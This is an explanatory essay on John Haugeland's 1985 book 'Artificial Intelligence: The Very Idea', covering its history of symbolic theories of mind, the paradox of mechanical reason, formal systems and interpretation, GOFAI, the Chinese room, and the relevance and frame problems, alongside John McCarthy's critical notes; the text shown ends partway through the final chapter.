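# John Haugeland's "Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea" (1985) and its reception

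## The book, its question and the paradox it starts from

*Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) is a non-technical book by the American philosopher John Haugeland on whether thinking could be a kind of computation. MIT Press published the 287-page book. Haugeland (1945–2010) studied physics as an undergraduate, taught philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh from 1974 to 1999 and then moved to the University of Chicago. In 1981 he edited *Mind Design*, a collection on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. His introduction to it, *Semantic Engines*, presents an early version of much of the 1985 book's argument. The 1985 book also introduced the name "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, for the research programme that treats thinking as rule-governed manipulation of internal symbols.

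The book has six chapters. "The Saga of the Modern Mind" is a history of the idea that thoughts are symbols. "Automatic Formal Systems", "Semantics" and "Computer Architecture" explain what a computer is and how its symbols can have meaning. "Real Machines" is about programs that researchers had built, and "Real People" is about what those programs lacked.

In the introduction, Haugeland says he wants to explain with an open mind what AI is about, to exhibit the philosophical and scientific credentials behind its appeal, and to look at what it has and has not accomplished. Ogilvie (1986) quotes these aims in *Book Reviews*, published in *AI Magazine*. Haugeland defines the goal of AI as creating "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". A program doesn't meet that goal just by doing a useful job, or by doing it as well as a person.

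John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field in the 1950s, kept page-by-page notes on the book and drafted a review of it, *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987). In the draft, he says Haugeland accurately describes the quarrel over building thinking machines. Scoffers are quite sure that the idea is as silly as a car that really hates its driver, while boosters are quite sure that success is only a matter of time.

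Haugeland leaves out a good deal on purpose. On page 5, in a passage that McCarthy copied out, he sets aside expert systems, the commercial programs of the day that stored specialists' rules for jobs such as medical diagnosis, because their makers had no psychological ambitions. He also sets aside the possibility that a computer might have some inhuman sort of intellect, like a Martian's or a squid's. His reason here is a hunch about the concept of intelligence: "human chauvinism" is built into it, and anyone who managed to shed the prejudice would no longer know what they were talking about. (The concept can still apply to all manner of creatures. It is just the only one we have.)

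Haugeland makes both exclusions because of his view of why AI matters. He writes that the only theoretical reason to take it more seriously than clockwork fiction is the suggestion that human minds work on computational principles. AI interests him "as part of the theory that *people* are computers", and an expert system could succeed completely without affecting the case for that theory. Haugeland infers that AI, psychology and the philosophy of mind have a single subject and differ only in their tools. McCarthy wrote "a muddle" beside that passage, since he sees AI as part of computer science and leaves the workings of human thought to other fields.

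### From Copernicus to Hume

If people are computers, then thoughts are symbols of some sort, and the first chapter is about how philosophers came to see them that way. On page 4, Haugeland describes a central tradition in Western philosophy which holds that thinking is the rational manipulation of mental symbols, or ideas.

The older, broadly Aristotelian account held that a thought is about a thing because it shares the thing's form. Copernicus cast doubt on this account because he explained the sun's apparent movement across the sky by the Earth's turning, which showed that a perception everyone shares can be quite unlike the fact behind it. Galileo separated perception further from its objects when he placed colours, tastes and smells in the perceiver and left only size, shape and motion in the object.

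Galileo's use of geometry matters more for the rest of the argument. According to *The History of Artificial Intelligence*, notes for a Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi philosophy course that assigns Haugeland's text, the leap was to see that Euclid's lines and planes need not represent space and can instead represent speed or acceleration. In Galileo's treatment of falling bodies, for example, one line stands for the time that has passed, and lines drawn across it stand for the speed at each moment. A body that gains speed steadily from rest is then represented by a triangle, and a body that moves at half the final speed over the same time by a rectangle. The two figures have equal areas, so the two bodies cover equal distances, each equal to half the final speed multiplied by the time. The proof works even though a triangle doesn't look like a falling body.

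Thomas Hobbes applied the lesson to thinking. Reason, he wrote in *Leviathan* (1651), "is nothing but Reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting names. Adding the names of the parts gives the name of the whole, and subtracting the name of one part from that of the whole gives the name of the other. For instance, body, animate and rational add up to man. In *Semantic Engines* Haugeland calls this the earliest expression of the computational view of thought, and he asks why it took three centuries to catch on. Part of the answer is that Hobbes had no good explanation of what makes a counter the name of anything, such as what makes a bead on an abacus stand for ten sheep.

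René Descartes further separated symbols from their subject matter. In his analytic geometry, the equation x² + y² = 25 describes a circle of radius 5, and a mathematician can solve problems about the circle by rearranging the letters. The same letters, rearranged in the same ways, can also describe two quantities that have no location in space. What they describe depends on the interpretation someone gives them. Descartes also separated mind from matter. In his view, minds have thoughts and feelings, while bodies have shapes and motions and push each other about according to physical laws, and neither kind of substance has the properties of the other.

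The last is David Hume, who wanted a mechanics of ideas to match Newton's mechanics of bodies. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), ideas are the particles, and they draw one another into the mind by association, through resemblance, nearness in space or time, and cause and effect. Hume compared this to gravitational attraction. The theory appeals to anyone who wants thinking to run by itself, because no one has to move the ideas. But association isn't inference. Smoke brings fire to mind because the two have occurred together before, and a jingle brings a brand of soap to mind for the same reason, but only the first looks like reasoning.

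Ogilvie sums up this history as a move from the commonplace that things are not always what they seem to the view that thoughts have no intrinsic connection with their objects. He finds that this leaves open what makes a notation suitable for symbolising some subject matter, and what makes a suitable notation actually symbolise it. Galileo and Descartes had made real progress on the first question, since one can show that areas behave as distances do. Haugeland mainly pursues the second.

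This is a history of an idea rather than of its influence. McCarthy, himself an AI researcher, thought it hard to trace any effect of these philosophers on the AI research of his day. He wrote that people in the field took their direction almost entirely from their experience with modern computers. He did accept Hobbes as one of AI's philosophical founders, along with Leibniz, who had wanted machines to do the calculating.

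### The paradox of mechanical reason

Hobbes and Hume both wanted thinking to be a mechanical process. Presumably they also wanted some of it to be reasonable. On page 39 Haugeland argues that it seems unable to be both, and he calls the difficulty the paradox of mechanical reason. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi reproduces the passage in full. In steps, it comes to this:

1. If thinking is computation, then to reason is to manipulate symbols that have meanings, and to do it by rational rules.
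2. So there must be something that does the manipulating.
3. Either this manipulator pays attention to what the symbols and rules mean, or it does not.
4. If it does, it can't be entirely mechanical, because meanings exert no physical forces.
5. If it does not, its manipulations can't be reasoning, because what is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean.
6. Therefore a mechanical process can't reason, and a process that reasons can't be mechanical.

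Step 5 is the easier horn to illustrate. Given the premises "All banks lend money" and "The river has two banks", a manipulator that goes only by the look of the words will conclude that the river has two things that lend money. The inference is bad because "banks" means something different in each premise, though it looks the same.

Step 4 rests on the claim that meanings exert no force. When someone shouts "fire" in a theatre, people who understand the word run, but a visitor who knows no English hears the same sound and stays put. They react differently because of a physical difference in their brains, and the meaning adds no push of its own. Similarly, if two officers agree that from tomorrow "rain" will mean "attack", the ink on the notes they have already written does not change. People also think about next week's dinner and about Atlantis, neither of which can exert any force.

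So the premise looks right, but it is less clear whether it gets Haugeland to step 4. Monetary value exerts no force either, yet a vending machine gives correct change because it responds to a coin's diameter and weight, which the mint has matched to its value. Perhaps symbols could similarly have shapes that match their meanings. But the machine still doesn't detect value itself, so it can accept a metal slug. This objection brings the argument to step 5.

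Descartes' dualism in effect accepts the conclusion. On this view, the manipulator is an immaterial mind that understands the symbols and isn't mechanical. In *Semantic Engines* Haugeland raises the standard objection. Minds and bodies evidently affect each other, as when someone decides to raise an arm and the arm goes up. But physical laws are supposed to account for every motion of every body in terms of other bodies, so a decision that moved an arm from outside the physical world would violate them. Few philosophers or scientists will accept that. Calling the manipulator immaterial also doesn't explain how it grasps what a symbol means, although it removes one reason for thinking that it couldn't.

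Keeping the understanding by putting it inside the head leads to a regress, though Haugeland shows why the idea is tempting. Particles obey the laws of physics infallibly and without effort, whereas people have to work at being reasonable and often fail. The rules of reason therefore look more like instructions than like laws of nature for thoughts, and instructions need someone to follow them who understands both the rules and the thoughts. That someone is the homunculus, a little person in the head who directs the thoughts "like a traffic cop". But the homunculus has to think to do this, and its thinking is what the theory was meant to explain. A second homunculus inside the first would raise the same problem. The series could stop only at a manipulator that works without understanding anything, and according to step 5, what such a manipulator does isn't reasoning.

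Behaviourists take another course and stop using thoughts to explain what people do. Haugeland has some sympathy with their motive, since thoughts can't be observed and one can make up a million combinations of belief and desire to account for any action. But he thinks behaviourism fails worse, because without mental terms psychologists can't even describe the patterns in ordinary behaviour, let alone explain them.

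Haugeland's own first reply, in *Semantic Engines*, uses the example of a chess-playing machine. Nobody supposes that it has an immaterial soul, and its decisions drive a printer or a screen without breaking any law of physics. It follows rules in two senses, keeping to the rules of chess and using rules of thumb to pick out plausible moves. We can explain what it does by citing those rules, without imagining a "compunculus" inside. Haugeland asks why any of this should be puzzling in a person if it isn't puzzling in the machine.

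Haugeland admits that this is a bit swift. It counts for a fair amount against dualism and the homunculus but for much less against step 5, because chess is peculiar in that whether a move is legal or good depends on the position on the board and not on anything the pieces stand for. Haugeland makes this point on page 100, where he remarks that chess is not an interpreted system. (McCarthy's note reads, in full, "Capablanca at age three succeeded in interpreting chess.") A machine that reasoned about rivers and banks would have to get right what its symbols stand for, a problem that a chess machine never faces.

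### The calculator and the tortoise

McCarthy attacks the dilemma using arithmetic, which is a better test because numerals do stand for something. In response to the second horn, he asked whether a calculator pays attention to the meanings. Everyone says that a pocket calculator adds, but it does not attend to the numbers themselves in any obvious sense. McCarthy thought that asking whether it really adds was entirely analogous to asking whether a person or an AI program manipulates ideas. The calculator has the advantage that we understand it completely. One can ask whether the fact that 7 + 8 = 15 makes the machine print 15, just as one can ask whether thoughts cause anything or are only by-products of the brain. McCarthy expected neither inquiry to be fruitful.

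He then asks whether the HP-28C, a Hewlett-Packard calculator that could rearrange algebraic formulas, pays attention to meanings because it has commutativity, the rule that a + b equals b + a, as an explicit rule. In an ordinary calculator, that rule is at most implicit in how the circuits behave. It is hard to see why making the rule explicit would matter, since some part of the machine still has to apply it, and that part works without a further rule about how to do so.

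Lewis Carroll made this point in a dialogue published in *Mind* in 1895, to which McCarthy alludes. Achilles offers the Tortoise a short proof. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A). Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing (B). Therefore the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it should accept Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise adds this as a premise, C, and asks why anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, and so on without end. A reasoner who must endorse each rule before using it never draws a conclusion, so, as McCarthy writes, "at some point the logic must be built into the machinery."

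This is a good objection to one reading of step 5. If every step of reasoning required attention to meaning, people couldn't reason either, so some steps in any reasoning must happen without it. Haugeland can accept this and still have his problem. A process whose steps ignore meaning must consistently reach conclusions that are reasonable given what its symbols mean, and the regress doesn't explain how it could. A calculator can do this because an engineer who already knew arithmetic arranged its circuits to match it. Neither Hobbes nor Hume had a comparable explanation for the mind.

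## How the book says a machine could reason

Haugeland starts with games to explain how a process can reach reasonable conclusions without regard to meaning. He describes a computer as an automatic formal system, roughly a game that plays itself. It can reason if its pieces also stand for things and its rules suit what they stand for.

### Formal systems

A formal system is a game in which players move tokens according to definite rules. Haugeland writes in *Semantic Engines* that to define one, you have to specify the tokens, the starting position and the moves allowed in each position. His example is peg solitaire, which uses a cross-shaped board with 33 holes. At the start, every hole but the middle one holds a peg. The only legal move is to jump a peg over a neighbouring peg into an empty hole and remove the peg it jumped over. The player wins by ending with a single peg, in the middle.

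The game is self-contained: the weather has no effect on which moves are legal, and neither does the colour, weight or price of the pegs. It is perfectly definite, since a peg is either in a hole or not, and nobody has to make a judgement call. It is also finitely checkable, because a player can find out whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland calls a system with all these properties digital. (Politics isn't self-contained, even if people call it a game, since almost anything can turn out to matter in it.)

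Haugeland shows why definiteness matters with two ways of betting at poker. Some players use chips, with blue worth a hundred, red ten and white one. Others use tablespoons of sand in the same colors and values. A bet of 613 takes six blues, one red and three whites. The bet is exact with chips, but if the sand is mismeasured by 2 percent, the error on the blue sand is worth 12 units, four times as much as all the white sand in the bet. In a long calculation, where each step works on the results of the last, such errors can grow until the answer is useless.

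Digital systems can also have the same structure while looking nothing alike. Haugeland describes a game with a start basket, a finish basket and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. The domino D4 begins in the finish basket and all the others in the start basket, and the player has to reverse this. Three dominoes form a triad if they share a letter and have consecutive numerals, or share a numeral and have consecutive letters, as B4, C4 and D4 do. The player switches a triad by moving each of its dominoes to the opposite basket, which is legal only if the middle domino and one of its neighbours are in the start basket and the other neighbour is in the finish basket.

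This game is peg solitaire in another form. If the rows of the board are labeled A to G and the columns 1 to 7, the middle hole is D4. A domino in the start basket corresponds to a hole with a peg in it, and a domino in the finish basket to an empty hole. A solitaire player who begins by jumping the peg in D2 over the peg in D3 empties D2 and D3 and fills D4. The domino player makes the same move by switching the triad D2-D3-D4, which sends D2 and D3 to the finish basket and D4 to the start basket.

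Haugeland calls two systems formally equivalent when every position in one has its own counterpart in the other, the starting positions match, and a player can get from one position to another in one system exactly when a player can get between their counterparts in the other. The tokens can differ a good deal. Solitaire has only one type of token, because the rules treat all pegs alike, while the domino game has 33.

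Changing only the material of a formal system leaves the system the same. Solitaire would be the same game with marbles, or with helicopters and a big enough board. Haugeland calls this medium independence, and AI researchers rely on it when they hope to do with transistors what brains do with neurons. McCarthy agreed that the material is inessential, even when the system is a person manipulating pieces of paper by rules whose purpose the person doesn't understand. But only formal systems are medium independent. Digestion isn't, since no arrangement of helicopters could digest food. So whether thinking could move from neurons to transistors depends on whether thinking is a formal system.

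### Automation

A formal system is automatic when a physical device moves the tokens by itself, according to the rules. To explain how this is possible, Haugeland uses a machine that the mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s. His slightly generalised version has an unlimited number of storage bins, each holding one token; a finite number of execution units, each with one rule; and an indicator. At each step, the indicator selects one unit to be active, one bin to read and one bin to fill. Given the token in the bin being read, the active unit's rule determines which token goes into the bin being filled and where the indicator points next.

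A machine that adds one to a tally needs only two units. Suppose that three neighbouring bins each hold a stroke and the other bins are blank. At each step the machine reads a bin and fills that same bin, starting with the leftmost stroke. If the bin holds a stroke, Unit 1 leaves it there and moves the machine one bin to the right. If the bin is blank, Unit 1 puts a stroke in it and makes Unit 2 active. Unit 2 does nothing, so the machine stops. The machine has passed over three strokes and added a fourth without any part of it needing to know what a number is.

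Turing proved that some of these machines are universal, meaning that with the right program they can imitate any other Turing machine. The program is more tokens in some of the bins. According to the logician Alonzo Church's thesis, a Turing machine can imitate any automatic formal system. Nobody can prove this in general, because the idea of an automatic formal system is partly intuitive, but it holds for every known well-defined kind. So if the mind is an automatic formal system, an ordinary computer with enough memory and the right program could imitate it.

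Programmers call a machine that a computer imitates in this way a virtual machine. One physical object can therefore be several machines at once. A computer running a chess program switches ones and zeros at one level of description and moves bishops at another. Haugeland thinks both descriptions are equally real, so he finds it foolish to say that computers only crunch numbers.

The book's chapter "Computer Architecture" covers Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century plan for a mechanical computer and the designs of Turing, John von Neumann, McCarthy and Allen Newell. The designs differ in how they organise the work. A von Neumann machine takes its instructions one at a time from numbered places in memory. In one of Newell's production systems, many if-then rules share a workspace, and a rule acts when its condition is met there. AI researchers mostly used McCarthy's language LISP because it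 was convenient, which is no evidence that people think in anything like it. The chapter concludes that the mind could have an architecture of its own, and cognitive scientists would have to find out what it is.

Interesting games are also hard to automate because their rules usually leave a choice of moves. A chess player typically has 30 or 35 legal moves. Haugeland estimates that a machine looking five full moves ahead at all of them would face 10¹⁵ combinations, and 10¹²⁰ for a whole game of forty moves. If it considered only three relevant moves at each turn, looking five moves ahead would involve only 59,049 combinations. To pick out the relevant moves, it needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as never trading a queen for a pawn. A machine that follows this rule infallibly can still lose, because giving up the queen is occasionally a brilliant move.

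This removes one reason for positing a homunculus, that people often fail to be reasonable. A chess machine follows the laws of physics and its own program perfectly and still makes mistakes at chess.

### Interpretation

So far the tokens have meant nothing. An interpretation is a systematic assignment of meanings to them, and Haugeland asks what could make one assignment better than another. He imagines a machine that prints strings of arithmetical marks, such as =5=1÷. They are gibberish if the marks have their usual meanings, but they might be in code, so he tries out two keys. In Key A, the mark = stands for nine, 5 for "divided by", 1 for "equals" and ÷ for eight. In Key B, = stands for one, 5 for "plus", 1 for "equals" and ÷ for two. With the other marks filled in too, four of the outputs come out like this:

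| Output | Under Key A | Under Key B |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| +1−5940 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |

Both keys turn the strings into equations, but the equations are true only under Key B. There are more than a trillion ways to assign these fifteen meanings to the fifteen marks, and most of them give nonsense. Key B can also be used to predict the next mark. If the machine has printed 7401, Key B gives "9 − 6 =", so the next mark should be ×, which stands for three. Key A gives "1 × 4 =", but its results are false at random, so it gives no reason to expect any particular mark.

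Codebreakers reason in the same way when they decide that they have found the right key. McCarthy listed the book's arguments from cryptography, on page 98 and after, among its good points. Next to that page number he wrote "Chaitin", presumably for Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. That idea fits because a key as long as the message can turn any message into anything, but Key B has only fifteen entries and keeps working however much the machine prints. Even if one key in a hundred made a given string true, only about one of the trillion possible keys would get through six strings by luck, and almost certainly none would get through twelve.

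Chess fails this test, and Haugeland doesn't count it as an interpreted system. Saying that knights stand for cavalry would be arbitrary, because nobody could learn anything about cavalry from the board or predict a move from facts about horses.

In logic and mathematics, people can design rules that are truth-preserving, meaning that they never lead from true tokens to a false one. For example, if x + 3 = 10 is true of the number of sheep in a flock, then x = 7 is true of it as well, and the rule for subtracting 3 from both sides mentions only the marks. If a system starts with true tokens and has only truth-preserving rules, everything it produces is true. Haugeland's motto for this is "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". Syntax here means the formal side of an interpreted system, which is the part an automatic formal system can handle. Haugeland calls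 a machine that works this way a "semantic engine", a name he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The answer to the paradox

Haugeland answers the paradox of mechanical reason by arguing that a single process can be mechanical under one description and reasoning under another. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* adapts his example of a machine that takes a string of letters and adds more letters to the end. Given cgmami, it adds egj. Described formally, the machine has followed a rule about letters, but under the right key, cgmami stands for 12 × 7 × 5 and egj stands for 420. The meanings don't have to cause any physical change in the machine, and nobody inside it has to read them.

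This is a good answer for arithmetic, since it shows exactly how a mechanical process can reliably get correct results without responding to what its symbols mean. But it doesn't explain what makes the rules match the meanings when no engineer has arranged it. In a brain, evolution and learning would presumably have to produce that match.

The answer is also much less complete outside mathematics, because most of what people say has to do more than be true. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, Haugeland notes, "Springfield" and "I don't know" both make sense as replies. Even "Chicago" makes more sense than the irrelevant truth that 2 + 7 = 9. A system's statements must also fit its surroundings. If it produces a certain token whenever a rabbit runs by, reading that token as a report of a flaming giraffe is a poor interpretation. Haugeland knows of no precise account of making sense,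 let alone of rules that would preserve it as the rules of logic preserve truth. He suggests the name "nonasininity-preservation" for the missing property and thinks this is one of the deepest challenges for cognitive science.

### What GOFAI claims

On page 113, Haugeland defines GOFAI by two claims. The first is that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, sometimes without being aware of it. The second is that this capacity amounts to a faculty for manipulating symbols automatically inside the head. The symbols needn't be English words. In a passage on page 93 that McCarthy quoted, Haugeland requires only that the basic symbols have arbitrary meanings and that the meaning of a compound depend on its parts and their arrangement, which is why "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things.

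Haugeland insists on page 112 that this is an empirical theory, which "actually says something about the world that could be false". Turing's theorem doesn't establish the theory, because it shows what computers can imitate, not whether people are automatic formal systems. The claim about intelligence would be false if skills such as riding a bicycle didn't depend on thought, and the claim about thought would be false if thinking relied on processes that aren't digital.

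McCarthy wrote next to this passage, "No, it's more like an open mathematical conjecture." He thought AI rests on a different theory, that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, whatever people have in their heads. His thesis resembles a mathematical conjecture because it is about which programs are possible, while Haugeland's is about people and so is a matter for psychology.

McCarthy and Haugeland also differ over what would follow if part of thinking turned out to be analog, or dependent on continuous quantities. McCarthy's example is hormones, whose amounts might determine some decisions. He would add a digital simulation of the hormones to the program, unless that took too many resources. Haugeland is more doubtful about such simulations in general. He argues that they work only when a fairly small number of equations and variables describe the analog system, and that a laboratory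 rat full of odd chemicals has billions of potentially relevant interactions. McCarthy's plan looks reasonable if only a few hormone levels matter, but hopeless if the program has to simulate the chemistry in detail.

### Model theory

McCarthy also complained that Haugeland's discussion of meaning leaves out model theory, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski. A model is a collection of objects with an assignment of an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. "Rex barks" is true in a model if the object assigned to "Rex" is in the set assigned to "barks". Further rules determine the truth of compound sentences from their parts. An inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every model in which its premises are true.

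This would have made the idea of truth-preservation exact. Haugeland comes close to it when he remarks that the rules of algebra hold whatever numbers the letters stand for. It would also have let him say how far the motto reaches. For first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that formal rules can reach every conclusion that follows from the premises. For arithmetic, he proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system can prove every truth. (Haugeland mentions the 1931 result in a note, and adds that most people think it makes no difference to cognitive science.)

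But model theory wouldn't have solved Haugeland's main problem, because the same sentence is true in many models. "Rex barks" may be true of a dog, and it is also true in a model where "Rex" names the number 7 and "barks" applies to the odd numbers. The theory doesn't determine which of these the symbols in a machine or a brain are about.

### Original and derivative meaning

The word "dog" on a page has meaning because people use it to mean something. Haugeland calls meaning derivative if it comes from something that already has meaning, and original if it doesn't. He told Costas Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006) that he drew the distinction so that philosophers could question their assumption that only mental phenomena have original meaning.

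The objection to GOFAI is that a computer's symbols have only derivative meaning. The Open University gives the example of a weather program, in which a value in memory may stand for the air pressure at some place to the people who built and use the program, but is just a token to the machine. The same objection applies to Key B. Even if it is the only sensible way to read the strings, the machine that prints them might mean nothing by them.

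Haugeland replied in 1981 that original meaning, unless it is magic, must depend on how a thing is built and how it tends to behave in its surroundings. The opinions printed in a book have no effect on how the book behaves, so we credit them to its author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when it met evidence against them, and it is hard to see whose opinions they would be if not the robot's. On page 120 of the book, he contrasts people, who seem to understand their thoughts, with "paper and floating magnets". Marks on paper don't move by themselves, and the movements of floating magnets have no meaning. A semantic engine's tokens have meanings and also move by themselves, so the engine is at least a better candidate than either.

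By 2006 Haugeland had become more demanding. He told Pagondiotis that nothing can be about the world unless it can be wrong about it, and that this requires someone who is committed to getting it right. A scientist has to care when theory and observation conflict, and must sometimes face giving up the whole theory. Haugeland was "quite confident that computational machines are incapable" of taking responsibility in this way. He argued that people can refuse to follow a rule, while a computer must execute whichever program has the highest priority. One could answer that a person who refuses is following a higher-priority rule, such as one of conscience. Haugeland called that idea "absurd, and even vile", but this does little to refute it.

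### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection in 1980. In Haugeland's retelling, a GOFAI system for Chinese can take in and send out sentences, and it has a store of common-sense knowledge, rules for choosing replies, and a processor that follows the rules. Suppose the rules are in English and Searle, who knows no Chinese, takes the place of the processor. The replies could be fluent even though he wouldn't understand a word of them. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle rests the argument on the claim that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it.

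Haugeland told Pagondiotis that Searle is right about the processor but that this is beside the point, because nobody had ever suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. AI researchers hoped that the whole system would, and the processor is only one part of it. Searle had already answered this argument in 1980. He said that if the man memorised the rules and the store of knowledge and did everything in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

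The essay's treatment of virtual machines suggests a response, since one object can be several machines at once. The man's brain would be running a second system, and what is true of one system needn't be true of the other, just as a computer's hardware doesn't play chess badly when its chess program does. Asking the man is therefore a poor way to find out whether the second system understands anything, though this doesn't prove that it does.

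On syntax and semantics, Haugeland agrees that marks don't fix their own meaning, which is why his fifteen marks have a trillion possible keys. He adds that a relation to the world makes one interpretation work and the rest fail. For anything like a person, he thinks this relation includes senses whose reports are usually correct and movements that carry out decisions. The Chinese room has neither, so even on Haugeland's account it is a weak candidate for understanding what "rabbit" means.

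Haugeland calls arguments like Searle's the hollow shell strategy, because they grant that a machine might behave just as if it understood but deny that it would really understand. He thinks critics of AI have a better chance with what he calls the poor substitute strategy, which denies that a semantic engine will ever behave that way. He compares the two to arguments about making wine from coal tar. One critic says the drink wouldn't be wine no matter what it tasted like, and the other says there is no way to make it taste like wine.

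## The book's doubts about common sense, images and the self

Outside arithmetic, a reasoning machine needs rules that keep its output sensible as well as true. By 1985, AI researchers had been looking for such rules for about thirty years. In the chapter "Real Machines", Haugeland examines how far they had got. According to Ogilvie, he discusses early machine translation and describes the behavior of two programs, the General Problem Solver (GPS) and SHRDLU.

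### Translators, puzzles and toy blocks

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Programs of this kind looked up each word in a dictionary and rearranged the results to suit the other language, but they did badly on ordinary text. Winograd (1973) explained that rearranging words and syntax isn't enough, because even moderately acceptable translation requires attention to meaning.

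Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote GPS in the late 1950s, partly as a theory of how people solve problems. It finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, then looks in a table for an action that reduces that difference. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. For example, a parent who has to get a child to school notices that the difference is distance, which driving reduces. If the car has a dead battery, getting a new one becomes the parent's next goal.

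The General Problem Solver (GPS) solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but a person first had to describe each problem in terms of situations, actions and differences, so the program did only the search. Writing such a description is easy for a puzzle, whose rules determine what is relevant, but much harder for a quarrel with a neighbour, where most of the intelligence goes into working out what the problem is.

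SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, looked far more like a machine that understood. It controlled a robot arm in a simulated world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could tell it in typed English to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it in the box. The program would work out which block "it" referred to, move any obstacles and carry out the instruction. Afterwards, it could explain why it had made each move.

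SHRDLU's blocks have a size, shape, colour and position, but very little else. They have no owners, for example, and nobody could choke on one. The program doesn't need to perceive them because it has a complete and correct record of where they are. In 2006 Haugeland told Pagondiotis that GOFAI treated perception and skilled action as mere interfaces to the symbol system. He thought the real reason was that nobody had any serious idea how to build either.

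McCarthy thought researchers still had a lot to learn from such small worlds, even from chess. Next to page 194 he wrote "Drosophila", the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. The comparison works only if the small world contains the difficulty researchers want to study. Fruit flies have the genes that geneticists study, but in a world of blocks a program rarely has to work out what to ignore, because almost every fact is relevant to almost every task.

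### The box in the pen

Haugeland illustrated that difficulty in 2006 with the sentence "The box was in the pen," which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, proposed in 1960. "Pen" can mean a playpen or a fountain pen, and most other languages use different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. People choose the playpen because they know that a typical box won't fit inside a fountain pen.

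A program could easily store the sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens. But it would also store what they are made of, what they cost, who uses them and much else, and nothing in the sentence indicates that size is the relevant fact. Haugeland calls this the problem of relevance. Storing more facts makes the problem worse because the program has more to choose from.

The program could try combinations of its facts until one settled the question. Suppose it has fifty facts about each of the three objects, or 150 in all. There are 11,175 ways to pick two of them, about 551,000 ways to pick three, and about 592 million ways to pick five. A computer a thousand times as fast could therefore try all the combinations of five facts in about the time the original computer took to try all the combinations of three.

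Context adds to the facts needed and can also reverse the answer. If the sentence before was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen after all. Haugeland asks what would happen with a whole conversation or a short story. Everyday sentences raise the same problem. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", the grammar doesn't determine whether "it" refers to the raincoat or the bathtub.

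Haugeland called relevance the defining problem of GOFAI and said that the results of a generation's work on it "were never better than dismal". He knew of no argument that it is unsolvable in principle. He drew his lesson from the history of the research, which had become tangled and then collapsed. This history is fair evidence against searching through combinations, because faster computers help so little with such searches. It is weaker evidence against symbol systems in general, since a better way of organising the symbols might have made the search unnecessary.

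### Moving one object

As Ogilvie reports it, the book illustrates the frame problem with a program that stores a description of a simple physical situation and has to update it after an object moves. If someone carries a tray from a table to a shelf, the cup on the tray moves too but stays the same colour, and a lamp that was to the left of the tray may no longer be there relative to it. If the program changes only the entry for the tray, its description will still place the cup on the table.

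The program could instead recheck everything. If the room held a hundred objects and the program stored one fact about where each stands in relation to each of the others, it would have 9,900 facts to check, and only 198 of them would mention the tray. Even in a space as small as a room, it would waste nearly all of its effort. To save effort, it would have to skip the facts that the move doesn't affect, and identify them without examining each one.

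McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who named the frame problem in 1969, meant something narrower. To describe an action in logic, they needed a separate statement for every fact the action left unchanged. Logicians have since dealt with this fairly well with a general rule that a fact stays true unless an action makes it false. But somebody still has to specify what each action makes false, and for a tray that depends on what is standing on it.

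People constantly update their beliefs in this way, so the task is possible. The frame problem is therefore a difficulty for one way of doing it, in which a system keeps a long list of separate facts and has to revise it explicitly.

Haugeland also suggests, in GOFAI's favour, that people's "easy, flexible good sense" may rest on rules and stereotypes, as long as these are fine-grained enough. He compares this to vision, which looks smooth even though the retina consists of separate cells. By stereotypes he means structures such as Marvin Minsky's frames and Roger Schank's scripts, which store what is typical of a kind of object or event. A restaurant script, for instance, has customers ordering before they eat and paying afterwards, so a program that reads that a man ate a hamburger and left can infer that he paid.

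Stereotypes would help with the box, since a program could keep typical sizes and contents where it would look first. But it would still need to decide which stereotype applies and when to give it up, as it must when the microfilm comes in. The comparison with the retina also breaks down at an important point, because adding rules, unlike adding cells to sharpen a picture, gives a program more to search through. The suggestion shows that rigid parts needn't produce rigid behaviour, but it doesn't explain how a program would find the right part in time.

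### Hot chairs and the Supertrap

In the last chapter, "Real People", Haugeland considers what people have that these programs lack. He starts with people's pragmatic sense, roughly their grasp of what others are up to. He thinks people rely on an ascription schema: they ascribe whatever beliefs, goals and abilities make a system seem as competent as possible overall. Suppose a man says "Careful! That chair is hot!" and then sits on it. If he meant the warning and dislikes being burned, he is a fool. So we conclude that he lied to get the chair, or that he enjoys hot seats.

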